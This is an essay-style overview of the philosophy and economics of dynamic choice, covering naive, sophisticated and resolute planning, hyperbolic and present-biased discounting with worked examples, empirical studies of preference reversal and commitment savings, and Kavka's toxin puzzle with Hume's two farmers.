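# Myopic Planning and Temptation: When Short-Horizon Choice Is Rational and When It Defeats an Agent's Aims

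## Choosing over time: the puzzle and the terms it needs

Dynamic choice is the study of decisions an agent makes in sequence, where early decisions settle which options remain later and the agent's preferences may change along the way. Economists, psychologists and philosophers all work on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes the central difficulty: each choice in a series can seem to serve a person's concerns well while the series as a whole serves them badly. Someone who means to save for retirement but spends each contribution on one last indulgence is in this position.

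A person has a short horizon when they plan without looking ahead or take whatever looks best at the time. Whether this is always a mistake depends on the standard applied. The usual standard in this field is instrumental rationality, which means choosing well relative to one's own aims, whatever they are. Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes it as taking the best means to one's ends, and treats the ends themselves as beyond rational criticism. By this standard, a person can't be faulted simply for liking television.

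### One episode or two

Thoma (2017) sets out the problem in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* with an example about watching television. A viewer can stream a programme during her afternoon coffee break. If she watches nothing (outcome O0), she gets all her work done but has a boring break. If she watches one episode (O1), she has an interesting break and still gets all her work done. If she watches two (O2), she enjoys both but doesn't get all her work done.

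Before the break she ranks O1 first, O0 second and O2 last. After the first episode her ranking becomes O2, O1, O0. After the second episode she returns to her original ranking and would prefer to have watched only one. Philosophers in this field use "temptation" to mean a temporary shift like this, towards an option that the agent ranked lower before and will rank lower afterwards.

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent will face, in order, with the outcome that each path leads to. The viewer's tree has two choice points, or nodes. At the first, when the break starts, one branch (don't watch) ends in O0 and the other (watch one episode) leads to the second node. There she can stop, which gives her O1, or carry on, which gives her O2. A plan specifies a choice for every node, including nodes the agent will never reach. The tree contains four plans but only three outcomes, because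 both plans that begin with not watching end in O0.

A naive chooser compares all the paths and starts on the one whose outcome she now likes best, without asking whether she will stay on it. At the start of the break that path is "watch one, then stop", so she presses play. When the episode ends, she compares the remaining paths in the same way. By then her ranking has changed and watching the second episode ranks first, so she ends with O2.

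A sophisticated chooser first predicts what she will do at the last node of the tree, then uses that prediction to choose at the earlier one. Decision theorists call this method backward induction. She sees that after one episode she will prefer another and will watch it. She therefore can't count on the plan "watch one, then stop", and pressing play amounts to choosing O2. At the start of the break she prefers O0 to O2, so she leaves the television off.

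Thoma has the viewer treat this prediction as certain, and the result depends on that certainty. Suppose instead that the viewer gave herself some probability *p* of stopping after one episode and, for illustration, valued O1 at 10, O0 at 6 and O2 at 0. Pressing play would then have an expected value of 10*p*, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0.6. A sophisticated chooser with a decent record of stopping can therefore reasonably press play, but this viewer has no such record.

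Like the naive chooser, a resolute chooser picks the best plan at the outset, but she then carries it out. At the end of the first episode she too ranks O2 above O1, yet she stops and gets O1.

| Chooser | Outcome | Its rank before the break | Its rank after one episode | Its rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | O2 (two episodes) | Third | First | Third |
| Sophisticated | O0 (no television) | Second | Third | Second |
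| Resolute | O1 (one episode) | First | Second | First |

The sophisticated chooser gets the awkward result. She prefers O1 to O0 before the break, at the height of the temptation and again afterwards, yet she ends up with O0. Thoma suggests reading her abstention as a form of precommitment that requires a sacrifice. Precommitment means removing or penalising a future option so that one's later self will not take it, and the viewer gives up the first episode to keep herself from watching the second. Thoma describes what she gains as "something I could have had for free", because if she had been able to stop after the first episode, she could have avoided the second without giving up anything.

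The same complaint does not apply to the naive chooser. She ranks O2 above everything else at one of the three times, so no alternative beats it at all three. We can say she has done badly by her own standards only if her rankings before and after the temptation count for more than her ranking during it. This is an additional assumption that most people will readily accept, but it is not obvious that instrumental rationality permits it.

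Bermúdez gives the problem a general form in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. An agent resolves to hold out for a larger, later reward. Before that reward arrives, the agent can take a smaller, sooner one, and for a time prefers it. At the outset the agent could have accepted some loss, which Bermúdez writes as δ, to guarantee the larger reward. In the television case, δ is the missed episode.

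The best-known example is Homer's story of Ulysses, which Steele and Stefánsson retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, and he would most like to hear them without being tied up and then continue home. A naive Ulysses gives his crew no orders, hears the song and stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast and gets home, though with some humiliation. The viewer has no equivalent of the mast or crew, so she can bind herself only by not starting.

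### Why resisting looks irrational too

The resolute chooser does best, but she gets O1 by acting against the preference she has when she acts. Giving in seems to defeat the viewer's aims, since she loses the work or, if she sees it coming, the programme. Yet resisting also seems to be a failure of instrumental rationality, because she takes an option that she ranks, at the moment of choice, below another one open to her. This puzzle is hard to escape on the standard picture of rational choice.

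According to that picture, as Bermúdez sets it out, a rational agent maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) using only the utilities it assigns at the moment of choice. Its earlier valuations matter only if it still holds them. Thoma traces the appeal of this picture to an assumption that rational choice theorists usually leave unstated, namely that an agent's preferences over outcomes are the standard for judging its actions. Given that assumption, an agent that acts to bring about the available outcome it ranks highest frustrates none of its preferences, and it is hard to see what more one could ask of it. Sophisticated choice then follows almost automatically, because the agent maximises at every point and correctly predicts that it will continue to do so.

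The economist Robert Strotz had already held this view in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He held that it is not rational to keep to a plan merely because it was best at an earlier date, if it is no longer best now. He saw nothing plainly irrational in a person who is at odds with their later self, but he thought rationality required the person to take the conflict into account. Applied to the television case, this view makes it rationally impossible for the viewer to watch exactly one episode, a conclusion many philosophers have found hard to accept.

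The reasoning here relies mainly on separability. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines this for decision trees as the principle that the rational status of the options at a node does not depend on parts of the tree the agent cannot reach from that node. When the first episode ends, the viewer can no longer reach O0, in which she spends her break without television. Perhaps she would never have pressed play without a resolution to stop, but on this principle neither that fact nor the resolution bears on what she should do next.

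Suppose a colleague happens to see the first episode without having resolved anything, and now faces the same two outcomes with the same preferences. If separability holds, what is rational for the colleague is also rational for the viewer. Both prefer O2, so both should keep watching.

The naive and the sophisticated chooser therefore make the same choice at the second node. If someone else had put the first episode on and the sophisticated chooser had sat through it, she would watch the second one too. Her foresight affects only whether she begins. Of the three choosers, only the resolute one violates separability.

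Edward McClennen, whose 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* is the main defence of resolute choice, thought this showed how much the principle gives up. As Adrian Piper explains his point in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, an agent that accepts separability approaches each choice as though it stood at the origin of the tree. It treats its own earlier decisions like any outside event, as causes of its present circumstances and not as commitments it has to coordinate with. For such an agent, McClennen wrote, the notion of commitment to a plan "has no meaning".

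The past can still matter to an agent of this kind, but only through its effects on the available outcomes or on the agent's present preferences. Suppose the viewer hates breaking resolutions. Then "two episodes and a broken resolution" is a different outcome from two episodes alone. She may well rank it below O1, and if she does, stopping is ordinary maximisation. Steele and Stefánsson use this point against resolute choice. They argue that any importance an agent places on honouring its commitments belongs in the description of the outcomes. Once it is included there, choosing against one's preferences for the sake of a plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". They suspect that defenders of resoluteness have in mind a different kind of tree, in which the agent is not really free to choose at the later "choice points".

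The force of this objection depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preference as a disposition to choose, in which case whatever the viewer does is good evidence of what she preferred. Thoma means an attitude that ranks one option above another, and a person can at least in principle fail to act on an attitude. If preferences are attitudes, the objection does not rule out resolute choice. But Bermúdez points out that its defenders must still explain how anyone manages it, given that the temptation is by hypothesis the stronger motive at the time, and why it would be rational. Decision theorists have written mostly about its rationality and hardly at all about how people manage it.

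Philosophers have tried to solve the puzzle in several ways. Some give up separability, for example, and Thoma questions whether preferences are the right standard of instrumental rationality.

Decision theorists also use "separability" for a condition on choice under uncertainty, that what an option yields in one state of the world should contribute to its value independently of what it yields in the others. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* illustrates this with a choice between cycling to work and taking the train when it may rain. How the two compare if it rains should not depend on what happens if it stays dry. This condition concerns the different ways a single day might turn out, whereas decision-tree separability concerns paths the agent has already passed up.

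### Three things called "myopic"

The meaning of "myopic" varies even more. Steele and Stefánsson use it as another word for naive. Bermúdez applies it to the act of giving in. Gustafsson reserves it for an agent that assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make, and contrasts this with naive choice, in which the agent considers a whole plan. These usages largely agree in the television case, where a viewer who asks only "an episode or nothing?" and later only "another or not?" ends up with O2, just as the naive chooser does. It is far more important to distinguish naive choice from discounting the future and from planning without forecasting one's own conduct, both of which are also called myopic.

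Discounting the future means giving a good less weight the further away it is. Strotz took this to be what the economist A. C. Pigou meant by economic myopia. An agent with perfect foresight can still discount, because discounting concerns how much the agent cares about later goods. Discounting also doesn't have to upset the agent's plans. Suppose the weight an agent gives a good halves with every day of delay. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5 to it now. It also chooses 10 units in 100 days over 15 in 101, since the extra 100 days shrink both values by the same factor. When the hundredth day comes, it still prefers the 10.

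Strotz called discounting at a constant rate the "harmony case". He showed that, in his model, it is the only form of discounting under which an agent that keeps reconsidering its plan will always confirm it. Such an agent could choose naively all its life without harm, as long as only the passage of time affected its preferences. It could still be criticized for caring too little about its future, but it would carry out its plans.

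A defence of discounting also does not help the naive chooser. Thoma specifies no discount rate for the viewer. The case requires only that her ranking shifts after the first episode and that she failed to allow for this. Such a shift can have causes other than discounting, such as the song in the case of Ulysses.

Andreou (2004), in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, uses "myopic" in yet another sense, for planning ahead without really thinking ahead. An agent plans myopically when it forms an intention without judging whether its situation and motives will be conducive to carrying out that intention when the time comes. Her example is someone who intends to finish writing a paper tomorrow, when a little reflection would reveal that she will spend the day on urgent chores. She has not focused on what tomorrow will be like. If she falsely believed there would be time for both, she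 would be mistaken more than myopic. Andreou notes that myopic planning differs from discounting. A person can care about tomorrow exactly as much as today and still not stop to think about it.

Myopic planning is closer to naive choice, and the same person may well do both. But a myopic planner has made no forecast, while a naive chooser may have an excellent one and ignore it. Steele and Stefánsson's naive Ulysses, for example, knows how his preferences will change but doesn't take this into account when he decides. The naive chooser also takes the first step along a path, whereas the myopic planner may so far have only formed an intention.

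The naive viewer does badly because she relied on a later step that she was never going to take. Pressing play made sense only if she would stop after one episode. Andreou, by contrast, rests her defence of myopic planning on cases in which forming an intention is worthwhile whether or not one acts on it, and in those cases failing to forecast one's own conduct may do no harm. Even if Andreou is right, her argument does not apply to the viewer, whose plan to watch a single episode is worth having only if she carries it out.

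## Discounting and changing tastes: economics and psychology from 1955

The television viewer's ranking shifts after she has watched an episode. Strotz asked whether a plan could also fail when the planner's tastes, means and information all turn out exactly as expected. He concluded that it usually would, because the planner's position in time changes, and for most ways of weighing the future that is enough to change which plan looks best.

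### Why a constant rate keeps a plan stable

Strotz imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and faces no uncertainty. Consuming an amount C(t) at date t yields a utility u. At date τ, which is "now", the consumer values a whole plan by adding up these utilities with weights:

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

The weight λ depends only on how far away a date is, and it equals 1 for the present moment. Reasons tied to a calendar date belong in u. In Strotz's example, I may care especially about drinking champagne next September 26 because it is my birthday, and that reason is as strong in March as in August. If I care more about the champagne as the day approaches, the increase comes from λ.

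The best plan at the outset spreads the stock so that a little extra consumption at any date is worth the same to the consumer now. Otherwise he could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. When he reconsiders later, the remaining dates and their utilities are unchanged, but each date is closer and so has a new weight. The old plan is still best only if the ratio between the weights of any two future dates is unchanged. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the division in 1957 only if the two years matter to him in the same proportion as before. In the harmony case this holds for every pair of dates, which requires the weight to fall by the same proportion in each unit of time, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k.

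Strotz doubted that people naturally discount at a constant rate. He supposed that most are born with weights that fall steeply at first and then level off. His evidence was casual: people resolve to start saving next month, car dealers advertise "nothing due for two months", and the United States Army customarily gave volunteers a furlough starting the day they enlisted. He thought upbringing teaches many people to discount at a constant rate, or at least to behave as if they did. He called the rest "spendthrifts", meaning people whose conduct departs from their plans, however much or little they save. He conceded that a spendthrift might be more conservative with money than a consistent planner with a low k.

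A person who notices the problem has two remedies. One is precommitment, and Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) tells his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He found the same strategy in insurance policies and in Christmas clubs, savings schemes that hold a depositor's money until December at a poor rate of return. He took his own nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, even though this meant giving up interest. He thought it rational for people to bind their future selves, and equally rational for those future selves to try to escape. He was puzzled that people did not precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because people who do not know what they will want or be offered will also pay to keep their options open.

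The other remedy is the sophisticated viewer's method, which Strotz called consistent planning. The planner treats his future disobedience as a constraint, like his budget, and picks the best plan among those he will actually follow.

### A worked preference reversal

Psychologists later gave the steep-then-level pattern a simple formula, which Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, trace to the psychologist James Mazur's work of 1987. A reward of size A after a delay D has the present value

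V = A / (1 + kD)

where k now measures how fast value falls with delay. This is hyperbolic discounting. Exponential discounting, the constant-rate kind, multiplies the reward by a fixed factor d for each day of delay, so that V = A · d^D.

Suppose an agent can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15. The table gives the value of each reward on three days, first for a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day and then for two exponential agents, one fairly patient (d = 0.9) and one impatient (d = 0.8).

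| Day | Hyperbolic: 50 / 100 | Exponential, d = 0.9: 50 / 100 | Exponential, d = 0.8: 50 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 / 6.25 | 17.4 / 20.6 | 5.4 / 3.5 |
| 6 | 10 / 10 | 32.8 / 38.7 | 20.5 / 13.4 |
| 10 | 50 / 16.7 | 50 / 59.0 | 50 / 32.8 |

The hyperbolic agent at first prefers the larger reward. On day 6, four days before the smaller reward arrives, it values the two equally, and after that it prefers the 50. Economists and psychologists call a switch caused by the passage of time alone a preference reversal. The agent switches because the larger reward always takes five days longer, and those five days matter more as the total wait shrinks. On day 0 it divides the rewards by 11 and 16, which are close enough that the larger reward is still worth more, but on day 10 it divides them by 1 and 6, which makes the smaller reward worth more.

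Neither exponential agent ever switches, because the larger reward is worth 2d⁵ times the smaller on every day. An exponential agent chooses the larger reward if d is above about 0.87 and the smaller if d is below that.

The impatient agent in the last column gives up 100 units to save five days, but it never departs from its plan. The hyperbolic agent does depart from its plan, although it cares far more about the remote future. It values 100 units a hundred days away at about 1, while even the patient exponential agent values them at less than 0.003. So either a short horizon or self-defeat can occur without the other. In *Time Preference*, Cheung (2024) warns researchers that differences in constant-rate patience predict who makes near-sighted choices in general, but not who will succumb to temptation.

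### Present bias and procrastination

Economists mostly use a simpler model of reversals. They keep the constant daily factor, written δ, and add one number, β, that marks down everything except the present:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

If β equals 1, this is exponential discounting, and if β is less than 1, the agent has a present bias. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968, and David Laibson took it up in the 1990s. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) explain the idea with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February both dates are in the future, so β applies to both and anyone would choose the seven hours. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, but β still applies to the eight. If β is 0.8 and δ is 1, the eight hours count as 6.4, so the worker puts the job off.

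Such people act differently depending on whether they foresee that their preferences will change. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone has to spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and will miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in order. The finished report is worth the same whenever it is written, δ is 1 and β is ½.

A writer without present bias works on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive writer compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and goes to the cinema intending to work on the second Saturday. When it comes, she compares 5 with half of 8 and goes again. On the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13 and goes again, so she has to work on the fourth and misses the best film of the month.

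The sophisticated writer reasons backwards. She knows that she would not work on the third Saturday, so putting off the work on the second would mean missing the film worth 13. She counts that later loss at half, or 6.5, which is still more than the 5 she loses by working on the second Saturday, so she will work then. Because she foresees this, she can watch the first film and delay the work by only a week.

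O'Donoghue and Rabin then reverse the case, so that acting now brings a pleasure instead of a cost. The same person has a single free ticket and must choose which film to see. The naive filmgoer plans to wait for the film worth 13, but in the third week she sees the one worth 8, because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated filmgoer foresees that lapse, so she would not wait in week two, when the film is worth 5, more than half of 8. Because she foresees that too, she goes in week one and sees the worst film.

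| Chooser | Writes the report in | Film missed | Uses the ticket in | Film seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Naive | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |

Foresight therefore helps with unpleasant tasks and can hurt with treats. It can also make people act too early. In another of their cases, a student would do best to write a paper on Saturday, but she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. So she writes it on Friday night, earlier than someone with no self-control problem would.

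Even a slight bias can lead to large losses. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that for any β below 1, however close, a naive person with enough opportunities to put off an unpleasant task can lose as much as the range of possible costs and rewards allows. Each delay does her little harm, but she decides afresh every time, so the losses can add up. A sophisticated person decides to delay only once, knowing how much she will lose by it, so she loses little if her bias is slight. When the rewards are immediate, the sophisticated person can suffer the large loss, while a slightly biased naive person loses little.

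Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, extended these comparisons to tasks of any structure. They represent a task as a network of states joined by steps, each with a cost. The agent must get from start to finish and sees the cost of its next step as b times its true size, where b is greater than 1. (When δ is 1, inflating the present by b has the same effect as shrinking everything later by β = 1/b.) They proved that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times that of the best route, however large the network. A naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the network's size.

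Suppose b is 2, and a chore takes 1 unit of effort today and 50% more with each day's delay. Each day, doing the chore immediately feels like twice the effort it actually takes, while doing it tomorrow seems to take only 1.5 times that actual effort, so the naive agent waits. After ten delays, the chore takes about 58 units. The sophisticated agent never uses more than 2 units on any task whose best route takes 1.

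Kleinberg and colleagues found the reverse for rewards, where a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total and a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share. They also considered agents that misjudge their own bias. When the aim is to keep costs down, an agent that overestimates its bias has a worst case no greater than the bias factor it believes it has, but one that underestimates it can do as badly as a fully naive agent. A sophisticated agent may even start a task for one prize but refuse to start it for a bigger one, because the bigger prize would draw a later self onto a costly path that the smaller one would not. These are all worst cases, and the proofs do not show how often ordinary tasks resemble them.

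More choice can leave a naive agent worse off. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination*, a person passes up a worthwhile project because she intends to do a better one that she will never finish. For the same reason, she may procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones. Freeman used a related effect to distinguish naive agents from sophisticated ones. An extra opportunity to do a task, even one that goes unused, can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, but never the reverse.

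### How often preferences reverse

Experiments going back to the 1970s have found preference reversals in pigeons. Ainslie, one of the psychologists who ran them, reports more mixed results for people. People regularly reversed their preferences when the reward was immediate comfort, such as relief from a loud noise, or when the delays to money ran to weeks, months or years, but not when experimenters paid them small sums over a single session.

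Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays to both. As the delays shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. This is strong evidence that reversals are common in such choices, but weaker evidence for the hyperbolic formula, because exponential discounting can also produce a reversal if people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, as many studies find. In the example above, suppose the daily discount factor is 0.8 for the 50 and 0.85 for the 100. On day 0 the 100 is worth more (8.7 against 5.4), but by day 10 the 50 is worth more (50 against 44.4). Strotz's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the same weights apply to everything the agent values.

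Glautier and colleagues therefore tested the formulas more stringently. In a preregistered study of 107 participants, they estimated how steeply each person discounted hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, then used the results to calculate where that person's preference should switch. Neither formula predicted the switches well. The hyperbolic formula predicted them somewhat better, though the exponential formula fit people's choices more closely. Glautier and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher examined only choices where the hyperbolic formula implied a reversal. Most participants did not switch, and those who did were as likely to switch in the wrong direction as in the right one. The hyperbolic formula captures the general shape of many people's choices but poorly predicts when a particular person will give in.

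Much of this research also has a design weakness, because it infers that people change their minds without observing them do so. In the usual experiment, researchers ask people in one sitting to choose between, say, £50 today and £60 in a month, and between £50 in a year and £60 in thirteen months. If people take the £50 in the first case and wait for the £60 in the second, the researchers infer that in a year they would switch to the earlier payment. As Cheung notes, people may choose the money today because they trust an immediate payment more or find it easier to collect. Asking the same people again when the date arrives is a more direct test, but it costs more and participants drop out.

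Cheung, Tymula and Wang ran a test of that kind with 697 Chinese high-school students from low-income families, using real money and food, and found strong present bias for both. In the working-paper version, students took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they made the decision that day rather than in advance. Cheung and colleagues suggest that some recent studies found no present bias for money because the participants were better off and had few self-control problems.

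In the largest synthesis so far, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies of the β–δ model. They estimate β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective publication. For other rewards, the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). A worker with a β of 0.938 would do the seven hours on April 1, while one with a β of 0.75 would put them off. Cheung and colleagues also found that the bias for real effort lies between those for money and for goods such as food.

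Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, had reached a similar conclusion from 220 estimates in 28 articles that used the same experimental method. People were present-biased on average, but results differed widely between studies, mainly with the type of reward, and researchers had modestly over-reported the bias. Individual experiments can find the opposite. *Task completion without commitment*, which tracked when people chose to do a piece of work, gives an estimate of 1.54 for a subsample of 52 participants, which would mean that they put extra weight on the future. One small group is weak evidence against 86 studies, but it is a reason not to treat present bias as universal.

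### Paying to be bound

If the hyperbolic agent in the table foresees its reversal, it has a reason to pay to prevent it. On day 0 it expects to end up with a reward worth 4.5 to it but would prefer one worth 6.25, so a binding promise to wait is worth up to 1.7. It has to act before day 6, because after that it no longer wants to be bound and would pay to escape a promise it had already made.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether ordinary savers want such a promise. With the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines, they designed an account from which depositors could not withdraw until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4% a year as the bank's normal account, so the restriction was its only added benefit. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered the account to 710 chosen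 at random. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Most picked a date, often that of a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta. For a small fee, 167 of them also took a locked savings box that only the bank could open.

After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about eight US dollars) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This difference equals 81 percent of what clients had held before the trial. The comparison includes everyone assigned to the offer, even the majority who declined the account, so the difference does not simply reflect keener savers choosing to open one.

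The survey had also asked hypothetical questions about money now or later. About 27% of respondents were impatient over the near future but patient over the distant one. Ashraf and colleagues list five possible explanations for such answers: temptation, hyperbolic discounting, discount rates that differ between particular calendar periods, greater uncertainty about the future, and careless answering. Only the first two give a person a reason to want a restriction. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account, which counts against the other three explanations. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

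Clients in the trial wrote down a savings goal when they opened the account, and Ashraf and colleagues allow that labeling the money may account for part of the effect. It is also hard to tell why more than 70% of the clients offered the account refused it. They may have had no self-control problem, or they may have had one without knowing it.

*Restricting Temptations* reports two laboratory studies in which participants chose the larger, later reward more often when they could bind themselves by removing the smaller one in advance than when they had to resist it throughout the wait. Those who gave in most often when relying on willpower were the most likely to benefit from binding.

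Precommitment can take roundabout forms. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, describe a gym that sells a basic membership for 1, plus 2 per class, and a deluxe membership for 4 that covers everything. A customer wants to take one yoga class, which costs 10 in effort and brings a benefit of 19. The basic membership is cheaper for a single class. But a present-biased customer with b equal to 2 feels immediate costs as twice their size, so on the day the effort and fee of 12 will feel like 24 and she will stay at home. Even with the deluxe membership, the effort of 10 will feel like 20, slightly more than the benefit, so if she foresees this she won't join.

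Suppose that she also hates wasting money, and feels half of any abandoned payment as an additional loss. Having paid 4, she would feel a loss of 2 if she stayed at home and a loss of 1 if she went, so she goes. If she knows this about herself, she buys the deluxe membership and ends up 5 better off. Economists normally count attention to money already spent as an error, but here it commits her to going.

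### Whose preferences count

We can't determine from measurements of β whether people who reverse their preferences are irrational. As with the television viewer, that depends on which of a person's rankings has more authority, and the person's choices would look the same whichever one did.

Strotz declined to decide which of a person's successive selves should prevail. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared the problem to a family of brothers who share an estate. The eldest always controls the annual proceeds, each year the eldest dies, and each one in charge has his own favourites, so there is no neutral answer to what the family wants. As a practical matter, he suggested trusting people's judgement about dates that are all some way off. Mr Smith in 1955 is as well placed as anyone to weigh the interests of Mr Smith in 1960 against those of Mr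 Smith in 1970, so he should be allowed to make commitments that begin a couple of years ahead. Strotz worried more about commitments that bring immediate pleasure but leave the person worse off later.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge their agents' welfare from an imaginary period before the first, in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. This is a natural standard for someone who keeps breaking resolutions, but it assumes that present bias is a mistake and so can't be used as evidence for that claim.

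In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being at every future date, which includes how their future looks from that date. They show that anyone who cares in this way must be time-inconsistent.

A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose I discount future well-being at a constant rate, giving tomorrow's a weight of ½ and the next day's ¼. A pleasure tomorrow counts for ½. A pleasure the day after counts for ¼ directly and another ¼ because it contributes to tomorrow's well-being, so it also counts for ½. Continuing the series gives weights of 1, ½, ½, ½, which is the present bias of the naive and sophisticated filmgoers. If Galperti and Strulovici are right about what looking ahead involves, a person's preferences can reverse because they care about their future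 well-being, so a reversal alone is poor evidence of a defect.

In some cases, though, the agent does badly from every point of view. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with a β of ½ and a task that the agent must do on one of three occasions. On the first, the task costs nothing and brings a later benefit of 1. On the second, it costs 5 and brings a later benefit of 8. On the third, it costs 1 and brings no benefit. The naive agent passes up the first occasion because it expects to use the second, finds the cost of 5 too high when the time comes, and is left with the third. None of its successive selves prefers that result to doing the task on the first occasion.

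The naive television viewer could at least say that two episodes were what she wanted most while she was watching, but this agent can't say that its outcome was ever what it wanted most. The sophisticated agent can fail in the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin construct a matching case in which it accepts a pointless loss early on purely to stop a later self from doing something worse. Both agents maximise at every step by their preferences at the time, yet end up with an outcome that they rank below another available one at every point.

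## The toxin puzzle and the case for resolute choice, 1983 to 1997

An agent can lose out by choosing the best option at every step even when its preferences never change. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined someone who wants the same things throughout and knows all the relevant facts, but still can't collect a million dollars that seems easy to get.

### A million dollars for an intention

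An eccentric billionaire shows an agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and after that she is free to change her mind.

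She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but the billionaire is paying her to intend to drink, not to be ill. Nothing she does in the afternoon can affect the morning's payment, so she considers forming the intention tonight and changing her mind tomorrow. This fails because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids her to hire a hypnotist, arrange to forget the facts, or precommit herself, for example by signing away all her assets to the political party she likes least if she doesn't drink. Kavka's story ends with her gritting her teeth as midnight approaches and muttering that she will drink it.

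Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, breaks the reasoning into steps, roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, whatever she does then.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
4. She knows all this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
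6. So she can't form the intention tonight, and she won't get the money.

Step 5 is the contentious one. Kavka defends it by arguing that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The prize gives her a reason to have the intention, but she has no reason to drink. If an intention were instead a command to oneself, or a decision wholly under one's control, she could simply produce one at midnight. Kavka compares this with belief, which depends on evidence. If someone offered me a fortune to believe that it was raining, I would want to believe it, but under a clear sky I couldn't simply decide to. He allows that forming the intention may be extremely difficult rather than impossible.

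Philosophers call this an autonomous benefit case. According to Andreou's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person in such a case benefits from forming an intention but not from carrying it out. In the most-discussed examples, carrying it out harms the person. Kavka had already found this pattern in deterrence, where the intention is conditional. A country may be safe from attack because it intends to retaliate if attacked, even if retaliation would only add to its losses.

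### Hume's two farmers

One way to argue that the agent can win the money is to try to show that drinking the toxin would be rational. Levy considers this the most popular approach among philosophers. David Gauthier takes this approach in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), accepting step 5 but denying that the agent will lack a good reason to drink. He begins with a two-person problem that goes back to David Hume.

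Two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. Farmer A's crop is ready first, so farmer B must decide whether to help him harvest it. Later, A must decide whether to help B. Each would rather exchange help than harvest alone, but would like best of all to receive help and give none. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* gives the full ranking:

| Does B help A? | Does A then help B? | A's rank | B's rank |
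|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | First | Fourth |
| Yes | Yes | Second | Second |
| No | No | Third | Third |
| No | Yes | Fourth | First |

A does better by not helping when his turn comes, whatever B has done. B foresees this and doesn't help either. Both farmers harvest alone and get their third-best outcome, although both would have preferred to exchange help.

A could solve the problem by sincerely assuring B that he will return the favour. (Gauthier sets aside talented deceivers, who would do even better.) But A can't give a sincere assurance unless he believes he will keep it. If he always does whatever will make his life go best from then on, he knows he won't keep it. A is in the same position as the person with the toxin, with B in place of the brain scanner. The main difference is that if A keeps his word, B gets his harvest in, whereas drinking the toxin benefits nobody. This may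 be why most people think it sensible to return the help but not to drink the toxin.

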